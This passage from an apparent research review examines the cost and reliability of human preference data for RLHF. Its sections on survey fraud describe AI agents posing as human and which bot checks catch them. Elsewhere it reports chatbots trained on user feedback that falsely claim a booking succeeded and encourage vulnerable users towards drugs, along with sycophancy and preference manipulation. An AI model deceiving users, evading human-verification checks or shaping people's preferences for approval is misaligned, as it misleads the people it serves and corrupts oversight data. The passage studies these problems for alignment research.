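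These ordinary wages are a better starting point for pricing a preference report. A lawyer can charge $400 because few people can do the job, and that extra pay should shrink if AI becomes better at it. The price of a personal report depends more on how hard it is to reach the right person. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot's advice affects people with a rare disease has to find those people, because nobody else can answer for them.

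Experience reports take more of each person's time, but a week of experience sampling still costs only $14 per person, assuming 42 one-minute answers paid at $20 an hour.

### What one comparison costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) gave an early estimate of the cost of comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. A person would read about 304 words, and Google's annotation service charged roughly 11 cents per 50 words, so a human comparison would cost $0.67. GPT-4 could make the comparison twice, once with the summaries in each order, for a total of $0.06. The estimate left out the cost of training annotators and setting up either system.

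The gap has since widened. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a human comparison at $1.30 and that of an AI comparison at $0.01 for chatbot answers or $0.02 for summaries. The AI price also covers writing the material and taking 32 votes from an AI judge on each pair. The human price is rougher because it comes from dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid crowd workers by the number of records it produced. Those workers were trying to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, not just choosing between two answers.

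At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI ones. A developer who spent 90% of the budget on human comparisons and the rest on AI ones would still get 14 AI comparisons for every human one. When Banerjee and colleagues trained three small models, AI-made data gave most of its benefit in the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, and only for chatbot answers. But an AI model judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well AI-made data reflects what people like.

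A developer can estimate the human cost for a particular project with a short formula:

cost per usable comparison = wage × minutes × repeats / (60 × share kept)

The wage is hourly, "repeats" is the number of people who answer each comparison, and "share kept" is the fraction of answers that survive quality checks. At $20 an hour, with three minutes per answer, three people per comparison and 80% of answers kept, the cost is 20 × 3 × 3 / (60 × 0.8) = $3.75. Small changes in the assumptions matter a lot:

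| Change to the example | Cost per usable comparison |
|---|---|
| None | $3.75 |
| One person answers each comparison | $1.25 |
| Each answer takes seven minutes | $8.75 |
| Only 44% of answers survive the checks | $6.82 |
| The annotators are lawyers on $400 an hour | $75.00 |

The slower and more wasteful cases are realistic. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes) just to choose between two responses, although the task was unusually difficult. The 44% comes from *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which asked crowd workers whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. The researchers paid $40.98 per 100 labels but discarded so many workers' answers that 100 usable labels cost $93.33. Labels from local students cost more, at $68.75 per 100, but were cheaper per usable label.

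Quick labels cost far less than either. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labeled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, which implies about 25 seconds per comment. GPT-5.2 did the same job for a tenth of a cent per comment.

Collecting the 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF again would cost about $600,000 at $3.75 each, which a large developer could easily afford. Learning individual tastes would cost more, because one person's answers can't stand in for another's. Twenty comparisons from each of a million users would cost $20 million at the same wage and speed, not counting repeats or discarded answers.

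### The dispute over spending on human data

Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labeling cost 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024. They added up the revenue of labeling companies such as Scale AI (about $870 million that year), Surge AI and Mercor, and compared it with the total reported cost of the final training runs for models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

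The comparison is uneven because the revenue figure covers everything the labeling companies sold, while the computing figure excludes experiments, earlier research and data center construction. Zhu and Kang state these exclusions, and their claim is only about the marginal cost of the final run.

They also give two examples where the price of the data is mostly an assumption. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples for reinforcement learning. If a person had labeled every example at $100, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. The other example, a small database-query model, needed $360 of computing and an estimated $60,000 for 600 annotations. A price of $100 might be right for a hard problem with an expert's solution. At $3.75, the price of an ordinary comparison in the example above, MiniMax's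 data would have cost $525,000, about the same as the computing.

Skeptics reply that developers spend much more on researchers and experiments than on experts who label or write individual examples. One estimate is that capping each company's spending on those experts at about $100 million a year would slow AI progress by less than 25%. Skeptics distinguish paying people to make data from researching better ways to make it. AI can increasingly generate tasks and grade answers, and models have improved at mathematics and cybersecurity without any sign that developers hired large numbers of specialists to label data in those fields. Much human labeling also seems to depend more on decent general judgment than on knowledge the model lacks.

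Both sides could be right, because labeling could cost more than a final training run and still be a small part of a company's research budget. The 25% figure is a judgment about what would happen without the spending. It can't be verified from accounts, but it addresses the more important question of how much the data contributes.

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) use "human data" in a third sense, to mean the books, articles and web pages that models learn from before any annotator is involved. For 64 models, they estimate that paying people to write this text from scratch would have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training. Developers mostly didn't pay the writers, so this is an argument about what writers deserve.

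None of these estimates separates spending on preference reports from other spending, so they don't show whether a developer who spends heavily on lawyers and programmers is spending very little on asking people what they like.

### Annotators who use AI

Paying people for answers doesn't guarantee that a human writes them, because workers can pass the task to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognize AI text, it estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform designed for researchers, and estimated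 about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%.

Summarizing is tedious for people and easy for AI, so these rates may not apply to other work. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a more ordinary survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing a better platform, at least for now.

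Both projects asked people to write, whereas an annotator comparing two answers only has to click. Asking a chatbot may take longer than glancing at two short poems, but it is more tempting when a careful choice takes seven minutes and pasting both answers into a chatbot takes seconds. None of these published experiments measured how often annotators use chatbots for comparisons.

Preference reports generated by AI could do more damage than careless ones. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by 73% to 27%, but 30% of annotators let a chatbot choose for them and it always picks B. A's share falls to 0.7 × 73%, or about 51%, which nearly erases its lead. If the same 30% had clicked at random, A would still have led by about 66% to 34%. Collecting more reports in the same way wouldn't remove the chatbot's influence.

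### How well detection works

The simplest check is to ask people whether they used AI, but many who did don't admit it. In the Prolific summarizing task, only 11 of the 31 workers whose behavior gave clear evidence of AI use said they had used it. In Xu and Malkin's survey, none of the Prolific respondents did.

Xu and Malkin looked for AI use mainly by tracking copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every open question. The thresholds matter because 31% of respondents copied or pasted something at least once, often innocently. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a separate Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste. Two human readers mostly agreed with Xu and Malkin's flags, but they considered 11 flagged respondents genuine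 and suspected six unflagged ones. The researchers had no independent record of who used AI, so nobody knows which judgments were right.

Blocking copy and paste removes the easiest way to cheat on a survey, but it doesn't make people care about the survey, and some give useless answers instead. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of Mechanical Turk respondents still used AI when copy and paste was blocked, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

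Software for detecting AI writing does badly on short answers. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compared one such detector with manual checks. The detector couldn't process 47 responses that the researchers considered legitimate, because the text was too short. It also labeled some other legitimate responses as entirely AI-written and cleared several suspicious ones.

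*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) measured how often detectors rate a random AI response as more artificial than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One detector scored 0.87 on AI-generated text, but only 0.50 to 0.55 when an AI agent filled in the survey. Another scored slightly below 0.5 on the agents' surveys.

Researchers don't always discard the AI-written answers they notice. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed AI-written ones. Of those 44, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them without special treatment.

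### AI agents as survey respondents

An AI agent can complete a whole survey on its own. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that an automated respondent Sean Westwood built in 2025 passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. These are questions with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to pick "disagree", designed to catch people who weren't reading.

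Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, sent nine agents through a survey 40 times each and recorded which checks caught them:

| Check | Agents caught on every run | Caught on some runs | Never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in text that the page doesn't display | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visit looks | 2 | 4 | 3 |
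| Recording attempts to paste | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Checkbox that people can't see | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Question about a visual illusion | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Cloudflare, which screens automated traffic | 0 | 0 | 9 |

No single check caught every agent every time, but the checks in the first three rows did when combined. That combination would be hard to use in practice because many people also paste. It would also stop working once agents learned to type their answers and ignore hidden text. The experiment used agents from early 2026 that nobody had optimized to escape detection.

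The agents' written answers differed from people's much more than their timing or ratings did. This makes agents harder to detect in preference data, because a click on A or B contains no writing to examine. Asking annotators to write a sentence about their choice would give a detector some text, but it would take them more time.

Using AI agents to fake survey responses can already be profitable. Rilla and colleagues paid people £0.75, about a dollar, to take the same survey as the agents. Commercial agents cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per run, and three agents built from free software cost only electricity for anyone who already owned a suitable computer.

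Even so, such agents seem to be rare. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by Rilla and colleagues, reports low estimates for most platforms, citing Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) among others. In a reply to Westwood, David Rothschild and others questioned the evidence that contamination is substantial. Low pay and the risk of losing an account may have deterred people so far, but Rilla and colleagues warn that low pay is a weaker deterrent when agents are cheaper. Xu and Malkin found that the commercial agents they tried, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. But when Rilla and colleagues instructed their agents to pose as human, only one regularly disclosed that it was AI.

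Better proof that a person is present doesn't have to cost much. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a test that hides a value in a moving pattern and asks the respondent to report it. Of 182 people on Prolific, 181 got it right. The test took about 11 seconds on average, which adds 6 cents per person at $20 an hour. It can confirm that someone is looking at the screen, but not that they answer the questions that follow themselves.

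### Fewer buyers and less independent answers

The supply of reports could also shrink because developers stop paying for them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human data later. If most developers start with AI feedback and never add human data, annotation companies will have less reason to recruit ordinary people. Some of the shift away from ordinary people may already be under way, as PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific. Falling demand would reduce the number of new reports without making them expensive, and more models would be trained on old ones.

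A person's sincere answer may also have started with a chatbot. Someone might ask an AI which kind of poem is better, find its reasons convincing and come to prefer loose verse. That person hasn't cheated, and keystroke records would show nothing wrong. If people often form preferences when someone asks for them, a chatbot's advice is one more influence, along with friends and critics.

The cost is in how much each additional answer adds. Let σ be the typical error in one person's report, n the number of people, and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors. The typical error of the average is:

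σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 reports cuts the error to a tenth of a single report's if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to about a third if ρ is 0.1 because many people consulted the same chatbot. In that case, the 100 reports carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and a million reports would do barely better. Friends and newspapers also make people's views correlated, so ρ was never exactly zero, but a few chatbots with enormous audiences could raise it. How much they have raised it for the preferences used in training is unknown.

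### Feedback from ordinary use

Chatbots have vast numbers of users who give feedback for free, which could ease worries about supply. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers shown side by side, and approve or reject an agent's proposed actions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers using side-by-side choices as preference labels. Unlike most paid annotators, these users judge answers to their own questions.

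A thumbs button records only the reactions of people who choose to press it. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with an answer and 10% aren't, and that 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones press a button. Every 1,000 users would then give nine thumbs up and five thumbs down, so about 36% of the feedback would be negative although only 10% of users were dissatisfied. Collecting feedback from a billion users would make the 36% figure more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. The bias could also run the other way if dissatisfied users left without pressing a button.

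Users also usually press a feedback button before they know how the advice turned out. At that stage, Liang and colleagues' misleading shopping chatbot was still popular. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites an analysis of real Claude conversations in which users favorably rated exchanges that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

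Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about approvals. A person supervising a coding agent may have to approve dozens of steps, and tends to stop reading them after a while. An approval given this way may show only that the person wanted to get on with the task. If the developer treats it as evidence of good work, training can favor plans that are easy to approve without much thought, with confident summaries and few details, which make careful review even less likely. Each step in this loop is plausible, but the loop is a prediction that Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate in a deployed system.

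Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers test for this by planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them, and by checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. To correct for differences between users who press the thumbs buttons and those who don't, a developer could ask randomly chosen users how well an answer served them, and ask again a week later. Many would ignore the request unless the developer paid them, and the feedback would then no longer be free.

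## How preference reports can be manipulated

A real person can answer sincerely and still give a report that someone else has shaped. Developers shape reports through the questions they ask and what they tell annotators about the AI. A model trained to win approval may learn to win approval it doesn't deserve, and a chatbot can change what its users want. People can also misreport their preferences to get the model they would like.

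### Leading questions

Some researchers steer annotators on purpose to help RLHF learn the right reward. RLHF relies on an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices, and if that assumption is wrong, the learned reward is wrong too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues kept the assumption and tried to get people to choose in line with it.

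The participants compared short routes for a vehicle on a map. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. A route that goes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin scores −2, while a route that goes three moves towards the destination scores −3, so an annotator who adds up the points picks the first. But the first route also leaves the vehicle six moves further from its destination, which will lose it six more points later, so an annotator who judges the quality of the driving picks the second.

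The lightest intervention changed only the wording of the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards adding up the points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge the driving. The effects were also hard to predict. On a map with tunnels that sent the vehicle somewhere random, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly increased people's tendency to judge the driving.

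Stronger interventions had clearer effects. When the screen displayed a calculated score for each route, people's choices moved towards that score, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate a score also worked, but only the simpler calculation still affected their choices on an unfamiliar task. The tests of teaching and wording had just nine or ten people per version. Their statistical analysis treated each choice, not each person, as a data point, so a few unusual people could have affected the results more than the significance levels suggest.

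Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the same point values, so they knew what people were supposed to prefer and could check whether steering helped. It mostly did, though in one case the learned reward got worse. Developers who collect choices between goldfish poems have no such check, so they can't tell whether a new wording of the question has clarified a preference or created one. They could at least measure how much the answers depend on the wording by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups.

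Annotators' beliefs about the AI also affect the preferences they report. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between faster and more cautious driving by a simulated self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car overtaking safely, and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The people who saw the crash favored cautious driving more than those who saw the safe overtaking. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 who took part, and included only choices they felt extremely confident about.

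People can reasonably want a clumsy driver to avoid a cliff road, even if it is shorter. Dandekar and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where artificial annotators judged routes past a cliff. When the AI never made random moves, it earned an average of 7.9 points after training on the choices of annotators who expected none, compared with 3.5 when the annotators expected random moves half the time. When the AI did move randomly half the time, it scored better after training on the choices of annotators who knew this.

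A developer therefore has a good reason to tell annotators what the AI can do, but also an opportunity to mislead them. Dandekar and colleagues consider examples misleading if they are unrepresentative. They recommend showing annotators an unfiltered sample of the current model's behavior, including its failures.

### Models that learn to please

A model can earn approval without giving people what they want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends videos and earns a reward whenever the user watches one to the end. Each user has preferences, such as a favorite genre, and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes a video is:

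P(finish) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Here Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit from watching, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100Δ_R², which doesn't depend on Δ_p.

Suppose one video suits the user perfectly but uses tricks that work poorly on them (Δ_R = 0, Δ_p = 0.9). The user has a 44% chance of finishing it and gains 10 points from watching. Another video suits the user less well but uses tricks that work on them (Δ_R = 0.4, Δ_p = 0.3). The chance of finishing rises to 78%, but the user loses 6 points from watching. The system recommends the second video. Across 150 simulated users, a system with full information about their preferences and weaknesses got about 77% of its videos watched and left people worse off. A system that recommended what they would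 like best got 46% watched and left them better off.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to show a similar effect on human judges. They trained small models to answer questions about a long passage or write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. People approved more of the trained models' outputs, even though accuracy had barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 30% to 48% for programs.

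This evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments, ran it again and found no support for the original claims. The programming experiment was already a weak test of human approval, because its training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests and used no human judgments.

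Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave a clearer demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, though an AI played the users. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on the AI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, the user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. In another scenario, it learned to encourage users who felt tempted to use drugs.

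A model can learn such behavior even if very few users reward it. In one version of the drug scenario, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. Encouraging everyone would have lost the chatbot far more approval than it gained, so it learned to use hints in the user descriptions to encourage those who were gullible or dependent, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would have seen mostly good behavior.

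Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the manipulation. Mixing in safety training helped little. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond, so their experiment shows what training on exploitable feedback can lead to, but not how much of that feedback real users give.

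In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users in early trials had liked the new model. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and released the update anyway.

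### How much human preferences contribute to sycophancy

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as agreement when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A chatbot should still agree with a user who is right. The researchers, who work at Meta, used an AI grader to measure how much the answers in three datasets of human comparisons validated the user. The grader's labels matched people's in about 92% of the cases the researchers checked.

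In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

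The datasets differed most on invalid claims about morality or relationships. Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF annotators favored it by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable answer. Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, which may make them more receptive to flattery. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

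Even a modest preference for flattery could have a large effect if training kept pushing the model towards whatever scored slightly better. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by testing three small open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were typically almost as sycophantic before that stage as after it, and sometimes more so. On a test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, all three did worse before learning to follow instructions than at the end of training.

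The result is good evidence that the preference stage wasn't the main source of sycophancy in these models, but weaker evidence about human preferences, because the comparisons in these open recipes came largely from AI models. Chatbots that had already been through preference training also produced some of the example conversations in the earlier stage, and those conversations may have passed on a human liking for flattery. Yang and colleagues put more responsibility on developers' choice of training data than on the people who compare answers.

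Measurements of sycophancy also depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. It also points out that SycEval, one of the tests Yang and colleagues used, varies the timing and strength of a user's objection together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the model's answer.

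Some sycophancy arises after training, when a chatbot receives information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Cleaner preference data wouldn't necessarily remove this effect.

Developers can still make flattery less rewarding. Ratings collected after people learn the consequences of a chatbot's advice reward pleasant falsehoods less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. After the GPT-4o episode, the easiest precaution is to test every model for sycophancy before release and hold back any that fails, even if users like it.

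### Changing what people want

Chatbots can persuade users to adopt new opinions as well as flatter the ones they already have. In experiments published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to be persuasive, including by having a reward model pick the most persuasive reply, made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. Conversations packed with factual claims were the most persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained.

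People can also pick up opinions from a writing assistant, without a debate. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found a similar shift on other issues among about 2,600 people. Most of them didn't notice the bias, and warning them before or after the task didn't reduce the effect. The surveys followed soon after the writing, so they don't show how long such changes last.

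Some changes last longer. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

These experiments all measured opinions, not which chatbot answers people prefer. But opinions affect preferences. Someone who has come to think that social media harms society will probably give a lower rating to an essay defending it. A chatbot that learns from ratings could therefore change people's opinions and so influence the standard they use to rate it.

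Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this problem formally. Write θ₀ for a person's preferences today and a₀ for what the AI does today. Tomorrow's preferences, θ₁, depend on both. If the AI earns a reward each day according to the person's preferences on that day, its total over two days is:

R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁)

The person judges the AI's first action, which also affects how the person will judge the second.

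Suppose an assistant chooses either an essay or a video clip for a user on each of two days. The user currently values an essay at 6 and a clip at 4. Watching a clip today would change those values to 1 and 10 tomorrow, while reading an essay would not change them.

| Plan | Both days judged by today's preferences | Both days judged by preferences after a clip | Each day judged by that day's preferences |
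|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, then essay | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Clip, then clip | 8 | 20 | 14 |

Essays are the better choice by the user's preferences today, but clips are better by the preferences the user would have after watching one. An assistant that scores each day by that day's preferences chooses clips, because they score 4 today and 10 tomorrow, while essays score 6 on both days. It gives the user something they like less today because this will make them easier to please tomorrow. The user reports their preferences accurately on both days, so better survey methods wouldn't solve the problem.

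Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. They find that every one either permits objectionable influence or risks making the AI too cautious to be useful. Five of the rules show the difficulty:

- Using the person's initial preferences would avoid clips here, but it would also hold people to old preferences after they had changed their minds for good reasons. If the assistant first met the user after they had watched a clip, it would keep showing them clips.
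- Using their final preferences rewards any change that leaves them satisfied. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.
- Looking only one step ahead would favor the essay today, but it can also encourage clickbait, which pays off immediately and disappoints people later.
- Forbidding the AI to change anyone's preferences would rule out useful influence, such as teaching.
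- Allowing influence only when every possible version of the person prefers the result to having no AI is safer, but it may leave the AI with nothing to do.

Suppose the user would read essays if they had no assistant. Under the last rule, the assistant couldn't choose clips, because two clips are worth 8 under today's preferences and two essays are worth 12. It could choose a podcast worth 7 under today's preferences and 5 under the preferences that follow a clip. Two podcasts would be worth more than two essays under both sets of preferences, with 14 against 12 under today's and 10 against 2 under those that follow a clip. If nothing like the podcast existed, the assistant would have to leave the user alone.

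Several of these rules require knowing how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI, which nobody can observe in someone who has used it. But a developer could randomly assign some willing users to go without the assistant, or to use a version that never recommends clips, and ask both groups what they want over several months. This would measure the assistant's average influence on preferences, though it could miss its influence on a small number of vulnerable users like those in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

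### What makes influence manipulative

The numbers in the example could also describe a good music teacher. If the essays were familiar pop songs and the clips were string quartets, the student would find the first quartet dull, then come to love quartets and lose interest in the pop songs. Many people would call this an education. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same can change whether the influence seems objectionable.

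On a common view in philosophy, persuasion gives people reasons they can assess, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. Cliffhangers look manipulative on this view, and an accurate argument about a conspiracy theory doesn't. False evidence is harder to classify, since the listener does reason about it. The philosopher Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulator's own standards for good ones. His account covers lies, but it is awkward to apply to Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to lie about bookings without anyone intending it to.

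Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses in making decisions. The biased writing assistant fits this definition well, because most people didn't notice what it was doing. But warnings didn't reduce the assistant's influence, so disclosing an influence apparently doesn't always stop it from working in the same way.

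Another test is whether the person would accept the change if they understood how it came about. John Christman has defended a version of this test in his theory of autonomy. It explains why the music student has no complaint, but the user who now loves clips may have none either, because they would judge the change by their new preferences. Requiring the earlier self to approve would be too strict. The philosopher Agnes Callard points out that people often try to acquire values they can't yet fully appreciate. Someone who takes a music class may not enjoy quartets at first, but they have chosen to try to enjoy them. The assistant's user did not choose to change their tastes when they asked for something to read or watch.

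Developers can act on parts of these views without settling the philosophical questions. They can require that a model's claims are true and its examples representative, which would rule out the false booking and the hidden failures. They can also ask people in advance whether they want help changing a habit or a taste. The clips remain a hard case because the assistant tells no lies and the user ends up satisfied. The best objection is that the user never agreed to the change, which a preference report collected afterwards can't show.

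### Exaggerating to get one's way

People can also distort their own reports. Suppose five people report how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Their ideals are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so honest reports give an average of 5. If the person whose ideal is 8 reports 10, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to that person's ideal.

Now suppose the developer uses the median, which is the middle report. It is 5 when everyone is honest and still 5 when the person at 8 reports 10. Any other report above 5 from that person also leaves the median at 5, and a report below 5 would move it away from their ideal. A method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The median is strategy-proof when the options lie along a line and each person wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. But it ignores how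 much people care. If the person at 8 badly needs a formal chatbot and the others barely mind, the result is still 5.

Annotators can exaggerate their preferences even when they choose between two answers instead of giving scores. An annotator with a mild preference for formal answers, who would honestly choose the formal one 73 times out of 100, can choose it every time. The reward model will then infer a stronger preference than the annotator has.

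Annotators can also help their favorite answer win by ranking a rival lower than they really would. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines people's preferences much like a Borda count, which gives options points for their place in each ranking. Suppose five annotators rank three answers, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Three annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B instead rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7, although most annotators prefer A.

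Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the damage can be much worse. With one existing method for combining diverse preferences, a single dishonest annotator can deprive the group of almost all the benefit it could have had. In their example, the annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about. This is a worst case, and they don't estimate how often such manipulation happens.

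They also prove that, without further assumptions, no strategy-proof version of RLHF (one where annotators can't gain by misreporting their preferences) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit with k annotators. InstructGPT had about 40 annotators, so for a group that size the limit is about one-fortieth. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategy-proof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both rules can work badly, because the other 39 annotators may disagree with the one being followed, or nobody may like either option.

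Using the median of annotators' preferences partly protects against manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a model can vary each relevant feature of its answers, such as formality or length, independently of the others. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature from that person's choices, then takes the median for each feature across annotators. It also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the behavior that does best under the least favorable plausible values. Annotators may still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each one answers more questions.

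Leaving out constants and minor terms, the guaranteed limit on how far the result falls short of the best one is:

√(d/k) + κk√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of annotators, n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the behavior that matters. Adding annotators shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The guarantee therefore suits a small group of people who each make many comparisons better than a million users who make 20 each. The assumption that features vary independently is also doubtful for text, since a detailed answer can't be as short as a vague one.

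Most paid annotators have little reason to lie, because they have no stake in the model. But people behave differently when they know they are training one. Lauren Treiman and colleagues asked people to accept or reject proposed splits of money. Participants rejected unfair offers more often when told that their decisions would train an AI, even though rejecting an offer cost them money. This probably wasn't dishonest, since they may have been reporting how they wanted an AI to behave instead of what they would ordinarily do, and a developer might want to know that.

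A strategy-proof method also has to count each person only once. If the person who prefers 8 opens two fake accounts and reports 10 from each, the seven reports are 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 6, a bigger gain than the person got by exaggerating under the average.

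## Getting more from fewer reports

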